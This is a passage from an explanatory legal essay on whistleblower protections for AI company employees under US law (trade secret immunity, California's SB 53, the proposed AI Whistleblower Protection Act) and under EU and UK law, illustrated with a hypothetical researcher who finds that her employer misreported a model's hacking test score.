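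In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021), however, a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the trade secret claims at the start of the case because FirstEnergy's own complaint showed that Michael Pircio had passed the documents to his lawyer and the SEC. Pircio had worked on audits of FirstEnergy, an electricity company.

An early dismissal spares the employee most of the cost of a defence, which was $300,000 in the invented figures for Ruth's case. But if a judge dismissed every case on the employee's word, that would also help someone who was taking files to a competitor and had hired a lawyer as cover.

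The immunity has two other limits. It applies to claims under trade secret law, and its text does not mention breach of contract. It also does not excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so a researcher who breaks into a colleague's account gains no protection by sending what she finds to the government.

### Contracts that conflict with public policy

An employer that cannot bring a trade secret claim may therefore sue for breach of the confidentiality clause. The employee can argue that the clause is unenforceable because it conflicts with public policy. This defense comes from the common law, which judges have developed through their decisions, and it existed long before any whistleblower statute.

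Courts usually decide whether public policy makes a contract term unenforceable by weighing the reasons for and against enforcing it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, the factors for enforcement are what the parties reasonably expected, what someone would lose if the court refused to enforce the term, and any public interest in enforcing it. The factors against include the strength of the public policy, how far a refusal would advance that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct is connected with the term.

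A report has a strong claim to protection from a confidentiality clause when it goes to an agency that Congress created to investigate the kind of wrong being reported. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination, was investigating sexual harassment at the drug company Astra, where employees had signed settlements promising not to help the agency. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order that stopped Astra from using the settlements to keep employees from talking to investigators. The court accepted that companies have an interest in settling disputes privately, but thought that the harm to the investigation outweighed it.

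The rule can occasionally protect a disclosure to a private person. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a firm had promised to keep its survey of an oil well confidential. It found that the well ran beneath a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The well's owners sued, but the federal appeals court in Denver refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped to conceal a possible theft of oil. An employee of an AI company should be cautious about relying on this case to disclose a model's test results to the public, which would be a much less obvious recipient than the neighbour, who was the apparent victim.

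Balancing lets a judge protect an employee who reports a false safety score and still enforce the same clause against someone who publishes a training method. But an employee learns whether the clause binds her only after she has spoken. If her contract requires arbitration, an arbitrator will do the balancing.

### Taking documents

An agency is more likely to act on a report if it comes with documents, but copying them often gets the employee into trouble. Mary Cafasso worked for General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defence contractor, and suspected it of defrauding the government. When she learned that the company was abolishing her job, she copied tens of thousands of pages of its files (almost 11 gigabytes). She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people bring fraud cases on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered.

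General Dynamics C4 Systems countersued Cafasso for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and won. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers who take documents, but did not decide whether to adopt one. It said that even if the exception existed, it would not cover her "vast and indiscriminate" copying of files, which included trade secrets, confidential communications with lawyers and sensitive government information. Anyone claiming the exception would have to explain why taking the documents was reasonably necessary for their case. Cafasso also had to pay $300,000 towards the company's legal fees.

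Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, had more success after he took files from the bank and gave regulators information about suspected wrongdoing there. The bank sued him. Erhart said that he had chosen documents related to his reports and that he had feared the bank would destroy evidence. In 2017 a federal judge in San Diego refused to reject his public policy defence before trial. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case against the bank.

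The difference is partly in how much was taken, but Erhart could also connect what he took to what he had reported. An employee who copies a whole drive because she has no time to sort it is in a weak position, even if the drive contains the evidence. She may not need to copy anything, since the SEC and other investigators can demand a document once they know it exists. OpenAI's 2026 policy treats taking documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law", which leaves the employee to judge what the law protects.

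### Companies that work for the government

KBR's confidentiality statements also influenced the law on federal contractors. In November 2014, several months before the SEC fined the company, senior Democrats in Congress complained that the statements could make employees think they were not allowed to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, as The Washington Times (2014) reported. An inspector general is an official who investigates misconduct in a federal agency's work. The following month Congress barred agencies from giving money to contractors that use such terms.

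A standard clause in federal contracts has implemented that ban since 2017. A contractor may not require its staff or subcontractors to sign an internal confidentiality agreement that restricts them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the federal investigators responsible for it. It must also tell current employees that any such restrictions in older agreements no longer apply. The clause covers only wrongdoing related to performing a government contract. It would protect a report that a developer had given a federal customer false test results, but probably not a report that a model sold only to the public was dangerous.

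The statute that protects contractors' employees, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, is broader. It covers evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a federal contract or grant. It also covers evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who reports such a danger must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of it, but she does not have to suspect that anyone has broken a law.

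She may take the information to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal spending for Congress), the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, or a court or grand jury. She may also tell a manager or other employee at the company whose job is to deal with misconduct. If the company punishes her, she can complain to the inspector general, then go to court if the agency denies her a remedy or takes too long. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

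Frontier developers do a lot of federal work. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A parallel statute protects defence contractors' staff in much the same way. A voluntary agreement to let CAISI test a model is less likely to bring a developer's staff under either statute, because it may be neither a contract to supply the government nor a grant.

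It is also unclear how the protection for reporting dangers would apply to AI. The statute does not clearly require the danger to come from the company's federal contract work, but an employer could argue that Congress meant to protect only reports about government business. The requirement that the danger be "specific" may be a harder obstacle. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a particular toxin fits that word fairly well, but a researcher's fear that her company is building something it won't be able to control may seem too general. The statute also excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies and does not authorize anyone to reveal classified information.

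### Dangers that break no law

Outside the contractor statute, the law generally protects an employee only if she connects her concern to lawbreaking. In their June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, AI staff complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

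An employee can sometimes connect a safety concern to a breach of the law through what the company has said. Lying about a model's hacking score to investors may be securities fraud, lying to a federal agency may be a crime, and lying to customers may break consumer law. California's SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Staff can therefore lawfully report more when a developer has made false public statements about safety than when it has kept quiet about a danger, even though the system is meant to bring dangers to light.

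Turning a safety concern into a fraud report also affects what the government can do with it. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, told Whistleblower Network News that the safest way to report AI safety concerns was an anonymous complaint to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates markets such as futures. That is sensible advice for protecting the employee, but the SEC's main expertise is in finance, and it has no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Senator Chuck Grassley has since sponsored a bill written specifically for AI whistleblowers, which his office promotes in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

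### Which of her four items can Ruth report?

Suppose that Ruth's employer, while raising money, showed investors its published report with the false hacking score of 12 per cent. She now suspects securities fraud. Her confidentiality clause cannot lawfully stop her from telling the SEC that the real score was 35 per cent, and she does not need her employer's permission. She can report the figure from memory, without taking a document.

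The email in which two executives settled on the false figure may be even more useful to the SEC, because fraud cases often depend on what people knew and intended. If Ruth received the email in the ordinary course of her job, copying that one message would be far easier to defend than copying a whole mailbox. If she got it by opening an executive's account without authority, the trade secret immunity would not excuse that access. She should also check whether the executives were asking a company lawyer for advice. If they were, the message may be privileged, and her own lawyer should decide how to handle it before she sends it to anyone.

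The test prompts could help an investigator confirm that the test was serious. They are also dangerous in the wrong hands and probably a trade secret. Ruth could tell the SEC that they exist and where the company stores them, or give a few examples to her lawyer in confidence. Sending all of them would be harder to justify, because the SEC doesn't need to rerun the test to see that the company misreported the score.

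She has the least reason to disclose the training detail. It explains why the model became so good at hacking, but the statement is false whether or not she includes it. She could say that the company had trained the model on hacking exercises and leave out how it prepared them, which is the part a rival would want. If the SEC later needed more, it could ask the company.

If the employer had instead honestly published the 35 per cent figure and released the model anyway, Ruth might think the decision reckless, but she would have no false statement to report. The SEC's rule would not apply, and neither would the trade secret immunity unless she suspected some other violation. If her employer had federal contracts, she could still tell an inspector general or a member of Congress that the model was a substantial and specific danger. She would have to explain why success against a simulated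 network showed a danger to real ones, and the unpublished prompts might be her best evidence.

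## What do US laws written for AI add?

The general federal rules do little for an employee whose company has broken no law but, in her view, is about to release something dangerous. California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. It requires developers to publish safety documents and added a whistleblower chapter, in force since January 2026, to the state's Labor Code. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect many more people, but it does not settle what happens when their evidence contains a trade secret.

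### Who may report under SB 53

SB 53 gives the most protection to what the California Legislature called a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and excludes a recruiter, but many jobs are harder to classify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Labor Code's list of incidents includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) if the theft leads to a loss of property. Everyone who works on information security might therefore count, though a court could also limit the definition to a small safety team.

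Employees outside this group can still report violations. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of any law. SB 53 created new duties, so these employees now have more potential breaches to report. An accountant who learns that her company published a false risk assessment or missed an incident-reporting deadline can tell the state's attorney general. Section 1102.5 does not protect her if she reports a danger that involves no breach.

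Neither law covers contractors. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one developer on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees. A specialist whom a developer hires for two weeks to attack a new model would have little chance. SB 53 does not mention former employees, so it is unclear how far it helps someone who resigns before reporting.

Staff may not know whether their employer has used enough computing power in training for the act to apply. In January 2026 LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the threshold. More companies have probably crossed it with newer models, but developers often keep their computing figures secret. A covered developer must tell its covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them every year, so if an employee has seen no notice, either the act does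 not apply to her or the company has broken it.

### What they may report

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, or that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety through a catastrophic risk. To report such a danger, she does not have to suspect that anyone has broken a law.

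As in the publication rules, the catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage reports, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new AI system so exactly. Read literally, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths. It may also exclude a model that would kill hundreds of people in separate accidents. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger to one person.

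LawAI also reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs. The text is less clear, since it refers to an attack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which might include one where a criminal chooses the target and then leaves the model to work alone for a week. The definition plainly excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an employee worried about a model's military use would have to rely on a different law.

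The act protects covered employees who report a foreseeable risk, so they can warn about a model before its release. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that employees are protected mainly after someone has already been hurt, which understates the protection. Most of the "critical safety incidents" listed in the act do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered and does not limit what they can report.

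### Does SB 53 protect speaking to the public?

Some commentary on SB 53 describes it as protecting employees who speak out publicly. It does not. The act protects a covered employee who gives information to:

- California's attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the public, and it has no exception for emergencies. LawAI reaches the same conclusion. Section 1102.5 does not protect such disclosures either, because it covers only reports to public bodies and to certain people inside the company. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR. SB 53 probably did not protect those communications, whatever they contained.

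The act does not define "federal authority". The SEC would surely count, and CAISI probably would, but LawAI doubts that members of Congress would. A covered employee who wants to warn a senator about a danger would be safer also reporting it to the attorney general, though that report would not make the conversation with the senator a protected disclosure.

The attorney general's power to act on the warning is also uncertain. He can sue a developer that breaks SB 53, but LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to act on a danger that violates no law. He may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but he must first "strongly" consider any risk to trade secrets and security.

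### Which contracts the act forbids

A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. Because the ban covers enforcement, it applies to agreements that people signed before 2026. Unlike most override provisions, SB 53 does not declare such a clause void, but a court is very unlikely to enforce a term that a statute forbids the company to enforce. The clause would still bind the employee if she took the same information to a newspaper.

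Legislators strengthened this part of the bill during 2025. The March version banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy", the wording of the older section 1102.5, which left room to argue about whether the ban covered individual contracts. By 2 September the bill also named contracts, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote on it.

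SB 53 might still allow some restrictive terms. It forbids contracts that "prevent" a report, whereas the SEC's rule forbids companies to "impede" one. A clause requiring employees to notify the company before going to the attorney general would discourage reports, but a company could argue that it did not prevent them. SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts also applies here, so a secret federal testing agreement that barred disclosures to state officials might override an employee's right to tell the attorney general about the results.

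### The internal channel

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

This gives a company's board regular information that managers might otherwise withhold. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the act overall but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights. The notices alone could help, since workers tend to assume that any clause they have signed is valid.

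If only a few people know about a failed test, the company can guess who made an anonymous report about it, and LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops the company from trying to find out. The law lets an employee use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but she has a claim for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for the belief. She could therefore lose her job over an honest but poorly founded report if the company identified her.

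### Going to court

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her, even if it was not the main one. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without her report. This would help in the common situation where an employer dismisses a critic and cites some other misconduct, because the employer has most of the evidence about its own motives.

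She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one that puts her back in her job. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. For someone whose shares vest every few months, returning to work quickly may be worth more than compensation years later. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

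San Francisco Public Press objected in an article that SB 53 does not address threats to cancel equity like the one OpenAI once used. The law does not mention equity in that context, but its general ban on retaliation could cover a company that took back shares because of a protected report. The article also misread a provision that stops a drop in the value of equity from counting towards the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe. That provision does not concern employees' compensation.

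The government's penalties for retaliation are small. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, and LawAI puts the Labor Commissioner's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. An employee's lawsuit is the greater threat, but SB 53 does not mention arbitration, so a company could try to move the dispute out of court if her contract requires arbitration.

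### How the bill lost contractors

The whistleblower provisions were much broader for most of 2025. In the March version, the California Legislature defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Ordinary employees were covered even if they did not work on safety. The 2 September version still covered contractors.

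Amendments dated 5 September removed contractors and limited the chapter to covered employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from six days later, warned that outside red-teamers and auditors would have no protection. Developers often pay these people to find dangerous behaviour. The amendments also left out engineers who do not work on safety but may see a problem first, such as a product engineer who notices that a safeguard has stopped working.

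Some changes broadened the bill. The March version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final act lowered to more than 50. The March version also let staff report false statements about risk but not other breaches of the law, while the final act covers any violation of its transparency rules.

Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the September amendments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The legislature withheld its records of direct communications with him. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had worried about losing trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into public disputes. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might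 use it unfairly.

That explains the companies' interest better than it explains the final wording. The act protects reports only to officials and certain people inside the company, so extending that protection to contractors would not have let them give trade secrets to rivals or reporters. Contractors who work for several developers may still be a greater security risk, but an NDA could restrict any disclosure the act didn't protect.

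Business groups raised a different objection in a letter that the committee quoted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called the bill an unnecessary special rule for one industry. They wanted it to protect only reports of lawbreaking, because researchers can reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. They also said the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects reports of public dangers, but its whistleblower section mainly concerns fraud. Anthropic supported SB 53 after the amendments and praised its "clear whistleblower protections".

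New York's RAISE Act instead relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and, according to LawAI, covers contractors. An outside tester in New York may therefore have more protection than one in San Francisco, where more of the work takes place.

### The first year

The public cannot yet tell how often employees have used SB 53. Their reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general's first annual summary is not due until 2027. The summary will give anonymised totals, so it may show how many reports he reviewed but not which companies they concerned. The best-known accusation under the act so far, the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came from outside the company and relied on published documents.

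A low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers were behaving well, that staff did not trust the system, or that staff had raised their concerns internally.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Any employer in interstate business could have to comply, including a hospital that uses an AI system to read scans. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs.

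They could report any violation of federal law connected with developing or using AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The danger would count even if no law forbids it or it threatens fewer than 50 people.

Sayidali and colleagues call this the bill's most important feature, and point out that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades. But the bill protects only reports of a failure to respond to a danger. If a company is already working on a flaw, an employee would need to reasonably believe that its response is inadequate to be protected. This limit is sensible, although a researcher often cannot see what other teams are doing.

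The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require a whistleblower to "reasonably" believe that the conduct qualifies. This is slightly stricter than good faith, which is how Luskin describes the requirement in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A whistleblower could be wrong and still be protected, but sincerity alone would not be enough.

She could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The bill clearly covers disclosures to Congress, while SB 53 leaves this in doubt. Like SB 53, it does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

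An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court for a jury trial. The remedies include her old job, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Doubling the pay matters in a small industry where one dismissal can affect a whole career. If she earned $300,000 a year and won after two years out of work, she would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest.

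The bill's override provision prevents any contract, including one that requires arbitration, from waiving these rights. It does not name confidentiality clauses, but a company could not use one to avoid the ban on retaliation. The ban covers threats, harassment and discrimination in the terms of work or "post-employment", which would probably include cancelling a former employee's shares. It is less certain to cover a lawsuit for breach of contract. A court might treat the suit as harassment, but the bill would be clearer if it made confidentiality clauses void for protected reports.

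The bill would protect an individual outside tester whom a developer pays directly. It might not protect staff at the evaluator METR from a developer, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for the person's work, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. A developer could still cut off an evaluator's access to its next model.

### Trade secrets and the words "lawful act"

S. 1792 protects a "lawful act" of providing information but does not mention trade secrets. This omission matters little for a report of a suspected crime, because the federal trade secret immunity already allows a confidential disclosure to an official. But the immunity applies only to a suspected "violation of law", and the bill's main addition is protection for reports where there may be no violation.

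Suppose a researcher believes that a new training method has made a model dangerously good at designing toxins, and that her company has done too little about it. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. To explain the danger to a federal agency, she has to describe the method, which is a trade secret. The company could argue that the immunity does not cover her, so her disclosure was unlawful and the bill does not protect it.

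She would have a decent answer. The bill calls an inadequate response to a danger an "AI violation", so her lawyer could say that Congress meant to treat it like any other violation. A judge might also doubt that Congress would invite people to report technical dangers and then let companies sue them for including the details. But the bill does not prohibit the inadequate response, and the label may not make it a violation of law. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every confidential report that the bill protects.

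SB 53 has a similar gap. It stops a developer from enforcing a contract against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger, but as a state law it cannot cancel liability under the federal trade secret act. In both cases the employee can reduce her risk by leaving out technical details that the official does not need.

### The bills in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. In July 2026, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it with the Senate's health and labour committee and showed no further activity. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become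 law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to start again with any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Sayidali and colleagues rate Grassley's bill above the whistleblower terms in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft. They find that the proposals largely follow good practice by protecting whistleblowers who act on a reasonable belief, covering internal as well as external reports, and barring contracts that force disputes into arbitration.

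Three more recent proposals focus on regulating the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The comparison covers testing, licensing and liability, but does not mention whistleblower terms. Each proposal could still affect insiders indirectly, because new legal duties would give employees more violations to report.

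The SAFE AI Act draft would probably make the most difference. It would require models to meet government safety standards, so a researcher who knew that a model had failed one could report a suspected violation of federal law, and the trade secret immunity would apply. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where staff could talk to them directly. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so a false test result in an application would be a serious matter. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so fewer dangers would count as violations under it.

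Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would override stronger state laws. This differs from the plan that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June, which could have put SB 53's protections at risk. S. 1792 contains nothing that would displace state law, so a Californian employee could use both federal and state protections.

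| Measure | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney general, a federal authority, certain people in the company | Developer may not make or enforce one that prevents a report |
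| California's section 1102.5 (in force) | Any employee | A violation of any law | Government agencies, certain people in the company | Bans rules and policies that prevent a report; SB 53 adds contracts, for covered employees only |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a specific danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | None can waive the protection or require arbitration |

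### What SB 53 would do for Ruth

Ruth tests whether models can break into computer networks, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. Her employer published a hacking score of 12 per cent when the true figure was 35 per cent. That is probably a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, and the executives' email could defeat a claim that the statement was made in good faith. She can tell the attorney general about the statement and the email, whatever her contract says. Unlike the SEC's rule, SB 53 protects her disclosure even if no investor saw the false score.

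If she worked in the finance department and found the email there, she could make the same report under section 1102.5. If she were a contractor, neither law would protect her, but S. 1792 would. A breach of California's law would not be enough by itself, however, because the bill refers to violations of federal law. She would have to say that the company had also deceived investors or a federal agency, or had failed to respond properly to a specific danger.

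Her position would be weaker if the company had published the true score and gone ahead with the release. SB 53 would then protect her only if she reasonably believed the model could contribute to a catastrophe. She would need to explain how success against a simulated network could lead to a harm such as an unsupervised attack on a hospital system or power grid that injured more than 50 people. The test prompts might help her show that the simulation was realistic. Under S. 1792, she could report a much smaller danger, such as an attack that would shut down one hospital, if she reasonably believed the company's safeguards were inadequate.

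The training detail would still be the riskiest thing for her to hand over, because neither measure clearly protects her from a federal trade secret claim if she reveals it to report a danger that involves no violation of law.

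## How do European and British laws treat the same clauses?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employee who gives confidential information to a newspaper can sometimes keep her legal protection, whereas California's SB 53 never protects such a disclosure. Both stop employers from using contracts to block protected reports. They differ most over dangers that break no law. British law can protect an employee who warns about such a danger, while EU law usually requires her to suspect a breach of the law.

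### How three EU laws fit together

The central law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so an employee in Paris relies on the French law that implements it. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and network security. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within those fields. She can go to the authorities without telling her employer first.

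Someone who meets these conditions does not breach "any restriction on disclosure of information", including confidentiality clauses and NDAs, provided she reasonably believed that disclosing the information was "necessary for revealing a breach". She is also not liable for how she obtained it, unless doing so was a crime in itself. She would usually be protected if she copied a file against company policy, but not if she broke into a colleague's account. The directive does not affect the rules on classified information and lawyers' privilege.

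No contract can waive or limit these rights, including by sending future disputes to arbitration. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or brings "vexatious proceedings" against a whistleblower. A company could therefore be penalised for threatening to enforce a clause that it knows is void, whereas many American rules only help employees defend themselves after the company sues.

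Under Article 5(b) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Anyone can use this exception, including a journalist or an outside evaluator, and "misconduct" may include conduct that is unethical but legal. But the exception defeats only the trade secret claim and does not stop a company from firing an employee who made the disclosure. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law from dismissal, and treats their disclosure of a trade secret as lawful.

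The third law is the *EU AI Act*, whose Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. That article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, an employee had to connect her report to an EU law that the directive already covered. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that this was possible for many AI Act violations because the act is a product safety law.

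In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for many "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, now apply from December 2027. Until then, an employee who reports that such a system fails those rules may not be reporting a breach. The delay matters less to staff at frontier developers, because the developers' duties for general-purpose models already apply.

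### What the AI Office accepts

The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names.

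AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, reports that three staff members receive all messages and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying details with anyone else. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back on its investigation within three months, or six in some cases.

The office welcomes information about possible violations of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Legal protection is narrower. If an employee reports a danger that involves no breach of law, experts may read her report, but her employer could still try to enforce her confidentiality clause. Her main defence would then be anonymity, which is hard to keep in a small team.

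### Does EU law cover a danger that breaks no law?

EU law generally does not protect employees who report dangerous but lawful conduct, though there may be an exception. The Whistleblower Directive defines a breach to include a lawful act that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the EU rules it covers. One purpose of the AI Act is to protect health and safety, so an employee could argue that a reckless release defeats it. Her employer could answer that Article 87 of the Act mentions only "infringements". The courts have not settled the point.

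A better argument is that the danger itself is evidence of a breach. EU law requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. According to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026), systemic risks include loss of control, "cyber offense" and chemical or biological incidents. If a developer finds that its model is good at hacking and does little about it, an employee can reasonably suspect that the developer has broken this duty. The same inaction might not break any law in the United States.

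That argument fails where the AI Act does not apply. The act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, still contains that exclusion. The act also excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military purposes. An employee who thinks her company has complied with the act, but that the act requires too little, also has no breach to report. Member states may extend protection to such cases, so protection can vary by country.

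### When can an EU employee go public?

The Whistleblower Directive protects a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- She reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage could be irreversible.
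- She reasonably believes that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

A developer could release a model and its successor during the three months that an employee must wait, after reporting a problem, before she is free to speak on the first ground. The emergency ground would suit a case in which a model was about to leave the company's control, but a court might ask why she could not have messaged the AI Office the same day. All three grounds require a breach.

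The European Convention on Human Rights may protect an employee who discloses information even when the employer has broken no law. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist tax documents about the firm's multinational clients. Although the tax arrangements were legal, a Luxembourg court convicted Halet and fined him €1,000. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Halet v. Luxembourg* that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, because the information contributed to an important public debate. The convention binds Britain as well as every EU country. But the court weighs the public interest against the harm to the employer in each case, so an employee could not know beforehand that she would win.

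### Britain's list of dangers

Parliament added Britain's whistleblowing law to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* in 1998. Section 43B lists what a worker can report, including crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of the listed problems and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The worker need not suspect that anyone has broken a law. The danger may threaten only one person, and it may arise outside Britain.

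The danger must be existing, past or "likely". In a 2004 case about legal duties, an employment appeal tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. If judges read it the same way for AI, a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent might seem to fail the test. Her lawyer would answer that the law requires only that people are likely to be *endangered*, even if they are unlikely to be hurt. For example, a factory with a 5 per cent chance of exploding already endangers its neighbours.

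Section 43J of *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), the official text of these rules, voids a contract term to the extent that it would block a protected disclosure. It applies to any agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement she signed on leaving, but not to an NDA between a developer and an independent evaluator such as METR. The EU directive covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors.

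Section 43J cancels contract terms, but English law also imposes a duty of confidence on people who receive secrets, with or without a contract. Judges have long allowed a public interest defence to that duty. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two technicians gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on a breathalyser the police were using. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper use the documents, although nobody had shown that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. A test result that contradicts a developer's assurances is a similar document. As with the American public policy rule, the employee does not find out whether the defence works until after she has spoken.

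### Telling a British regulator or the press

A British worker's protection depends heavily on whom she tells. The law sets the easiest test for reports to her employer, and it also protects disclosures made to get legal advice. She can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, if she reasonably believes the matter falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true.

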